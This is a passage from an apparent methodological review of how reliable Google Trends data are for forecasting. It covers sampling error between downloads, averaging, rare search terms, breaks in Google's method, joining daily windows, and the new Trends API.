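For cases, the worst download gave an error 49 per cent higher than the best, although these terms were very popular at the time. Averaging the downloads lowered the error by 16 per cent for cases and 6 per cent for deaths relative to a typical download. For deaths, one download did better than the average of the downloads, but a forecaster could not have known beforehand which one. The test covers only one epidemic and no economic series, so the percentages may not carry over to monthly economic data.

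Forecasts change even when the researcher keeps the same terms. Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, downloaded travel searches for four Austrian cities on six days and used each day's data to forecast tourist arrivals one month ahead. The highest and lowest forecasts differed by 0.7 per cent of average monthly arrivals in Vienna and 5.1 per cent in Graz. In health research, Raubenheimer, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies*, reran four published analyses on 130 downloads each and found changes in the results that ranged from minor to significant.

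Averaging downloads protects only against matches caused by sampling error. Searches for "bread" would match background checks on gun buyers in every download, because both rise in the same season.

### How many downloads are enough

The number of downloads needed depends on the term. Cebrián and Domenech report in *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data* that D'Amuri and Marcucci made 24 downloads of "jobs" and found correlations of at least 0.99 between them. Averaging downloads makes little difference for such a term. The table applies the formula to this and other published correlations. The last column gives the approximate number of downloads that must be averaged for 90 per cent of the variance to be real rather than sampling error.

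| Searches | Correlation between downloads | Downloads needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Jobs", US | 0.99 or higher | 1 |
| Four Austrian cities | 0.79–0.94 | 1–2 |
| "US Inflation", US, 2004–14 | 0.44–0.64 | 5–11 |
| "GDP Growth", US, 2009–19 | 0.52–0.66 | 5–8 |
| "GDP Growth", Brazil, 2009–19 | 0.50–0.56 | 7–9 |
| "Refined Petroleum", US, 2009–19 | 0.29–0.43 | 12–22 |
| "Refined Petroleum", US, 2004–14 | 0.01–0.27 | 24 to about 900 |

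Older Google Trends data are noisier, which Medeiros and Pires attribute to fewer people using Google at the time. Raubenheimer and colleagues also found that earlier data seem to need more downloads. In an out-of-sample test that starts in the late 2000s, the first selections therefore use the least reliable data.

Averaging also takes time. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) point out in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google stores the result of a query for 24 hours, so repeating it on the same day returns the same numbers. Seven samples therefore take about a week and 15 take about two weeks. Smith's search models had an advantage over business surveys for only about two weeks each month, so waiting for 15 samples would use up nearly all of that time.

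A forecaster can instead average several downloads of past months in advance, choose the terms from those averages, and take the newest month from a single download. But the single download and the averages are on different scales. Each download has a maximum of 100, but sampling error can move that maximum to a different month each time, so the average peaks below 100. In Cebrián and Domenech's simulation of a rare term, a single download ranged from 18 to 100, while the average of 20 downloads ranged from 27 to 81. A new reading of 100 would look like a record next to the averages even if searches had only returned to their earlier peak. The forecaster first has to rescale the new download, using the months that both series cover.

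### Why rare terms suffer most

If a term appears $m$ times in Google's sample for a month, the standard deviation of that count is about $\sqrt{m}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Cebrián and Domenech simulated terms with 200 and 20 appearances, for which the error is 7 and 22 per cent. If true searches have a standard deviation of 15 per cent of their average, sampling error makes up 18 per cent of the variance in the measured series for the more popular term and 69 per cent for the rarer one. For a broad category with 20,000 appearances, it would make up only 0.2 per cent.

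Google does not publish the size of its samples, so researchers have to measure the reliability of the data themselves. In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues repeatedly downloaded data for three German keywords and compared the results with search volumes from Google's advertising data. The percentages show the average standard deviation between downloads, relative to the mean.

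| Keyword | Average search volume | Daily data | Weekly data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sofa" | About 200,000 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| "Dachdecker" (roofer) | About 40,000 | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| "Kurzarbeit" (short-time work) | 21,000–27,000 | 34% | 75% | 101% |

"Kurzarbeit" is the only one of the three with an obvious link to the labour market, and by far the least reliable. Few people searched for it before the pandemic, so Google returned zero for a quiet month in some downloads and a small positive number in others. The difference is large in percentage terms but may be only a point or two on the 100-point scale, which would have little effect on a regression.

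Search volume accounted for about half of the variation in reliability. Behnen and colleagues could not explain the rest, and their three keywords are too few to establish a general rule. In hourly data, "sofa" was the least reliable of the three despite being the most popular.

Sampling error does the most harm to methods that choose individual terms from a long list. For example, a rare term might have a true correlation of 0.6 with the target and a correlation of 0.27 between downloads, the highest figure for "Refined Petroleum" in 2004–14. In a single download, its correlation with the target would be about 0.31. The best of 1,000 unrelated series reaches about the same level by chance over 104 months, so correlation screening could not tell them apart. Averaging seven downloads would raise the real term's correlation to about 0.51.

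Root-term expansion adds many rare terms. Borup and Schütte dropped the rarest, but those just above the cutoff would still be noisy when they used the elastic net to select terms. Koop and Onorante's equal weights are less sensitive to errors in any single term.

Broad categories combine many queries before Google calculates the index, which helps explain why Kohns and Bhattacharjee found them more stable than single terms. Joining terms with plus signs, as Tuhkuri did, has a similar effect. If thirteen terms each appear 20 times in the sample, each has a relative error of 22 per cent, but a single query combining them has an error of 6 per cent, provided few searches match more than one term. The forecaster can no longer give the combined terms different weights, or drop the ones that do not help.

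Djorno and colleagues also combine related terms, then smooth the series using only past data and remove trends. When they forecast US flu hospitalisations, their model was less accurate with raw search data than with no search data, but the treated series improved its accuracy by 58 per cent nationally and 24 per cent at state level. None of these studies ran the same comparison on an economic target.

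### Breaks in Google's method

Averaging several downloads does not remove the effects of Google's changes to its method, because every download contains them. Google changed its method in January 2011 and January 2016, and its website marks another improvement to data collection in 2022.

Google's Health Trends service gives approved researchers access to search data. On 18 July 2022, Google switched the service to a more comprehensive sample and revised all the data back to 1 January. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) compared weekly series for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded in June, with the same series downloaded on 22 July. The median correlation between the two versions was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but only 0.26 for the first months of 2022, where the new values were mostly higher.

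The 2022 figure covers only about 20 weeks, so it is less precise, and the public website may not have changed by the same amount. But if many series jump in the same month, they will all correlate with any target that also rose at about that time, as inflation did in many countries in 2022. Correlation screening could then select dozens of false predictors at once. Using year-over-year changes confines such a jump to 12 months, and using monthly changes confines it to one, but both double the variance of the sampling error.

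Djorno and colleagues found another apparent break in early 2024, when the number of zeros in their flu data rose by 40 per cent and stayed high. They suspect Google made another update. More zeros can change which terms enter the pool, because a term that passed a minimum-volume rule in 2019 may now fail it.

These revisions also affect out-of-sample tests. *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* (Varian, 2017) quotes the economist Simon van Norden's complaint that past values available now differ from those available earlier. A researcher can end a download in 2014 to imitate what a forecaster would have seen then, but the numbers still come from a new sample.

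### Joining separately scaled periods

One request for monthly data covers the whole period since 2004, but Google supplies daily data only for windows of about eight months, each scaled so that its highest value is 100. To join two windows, a researcher compares the days they share. If the earlier window averages 60 over those days and the later one 40, the researcher multiplies the later window by 1.5.

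Sampling error affects each of these factors, and the errors build up along the chain. Twenty years of daily data need at least 30 windows. If each factor has an independent error of 2 per cent, the last window's level is off by about 11 per cent relative to the first. The accumulated error drifts like a random walk, so it can easily correlate with a persistent economic series.

*The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) combines joining with averaging. Its method moves a 244-day window forward one day at a time, so that each date in 2016 and 2017 appears in 244 windows, then puts the windows on a common scale and averages them. The method required 974 downloads per search term.

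Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021), in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, found that daily data fail to capture long-run trends, and developed a procedure that corrects this and reduces sampling noise. The R function *ts_gtrends_mwd* combines daily, weekly and monthly downloads using the Chow–Lin method, a standard way to make a frequent series agree with a less frequent one. The monthly data determine the long-run path, and the daily data fill in the movements within each month.

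### What the Trends API changes

The API that Google released in alpha on 24 July 2025 removes the need for these factors. It keeps the same scale across requests, so a forecaster can download only the latest period and add it to earlier data, or compare dozens of terms directly. The values are still relative measures of search interest. Google's announcement does not mention a larger sample or a reduction in sampling error, so forecasters should still check how much the results of repeated requests differ.

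Few researchers can use the Google Trends API so far. Urman, Hannák and Baumann did not have access when they wrote *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026). *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the documentation still described the API as an alpha in August 2026, with no date for a general release. Pytrends, an unofficial tool that many people used to automate downloads from the website, has not been actively developed since April 2025, so downloading long lists of terms repeatedly may take more work.

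Because the API's data is limited to 1,800 days, a window ending in early December 2026 starts at the very end of 2021 and avoids the January 2022 break almost entirely. Forecasters with access could also save the data each month to build a longer history on one scale, as long as Google does not change its method again.
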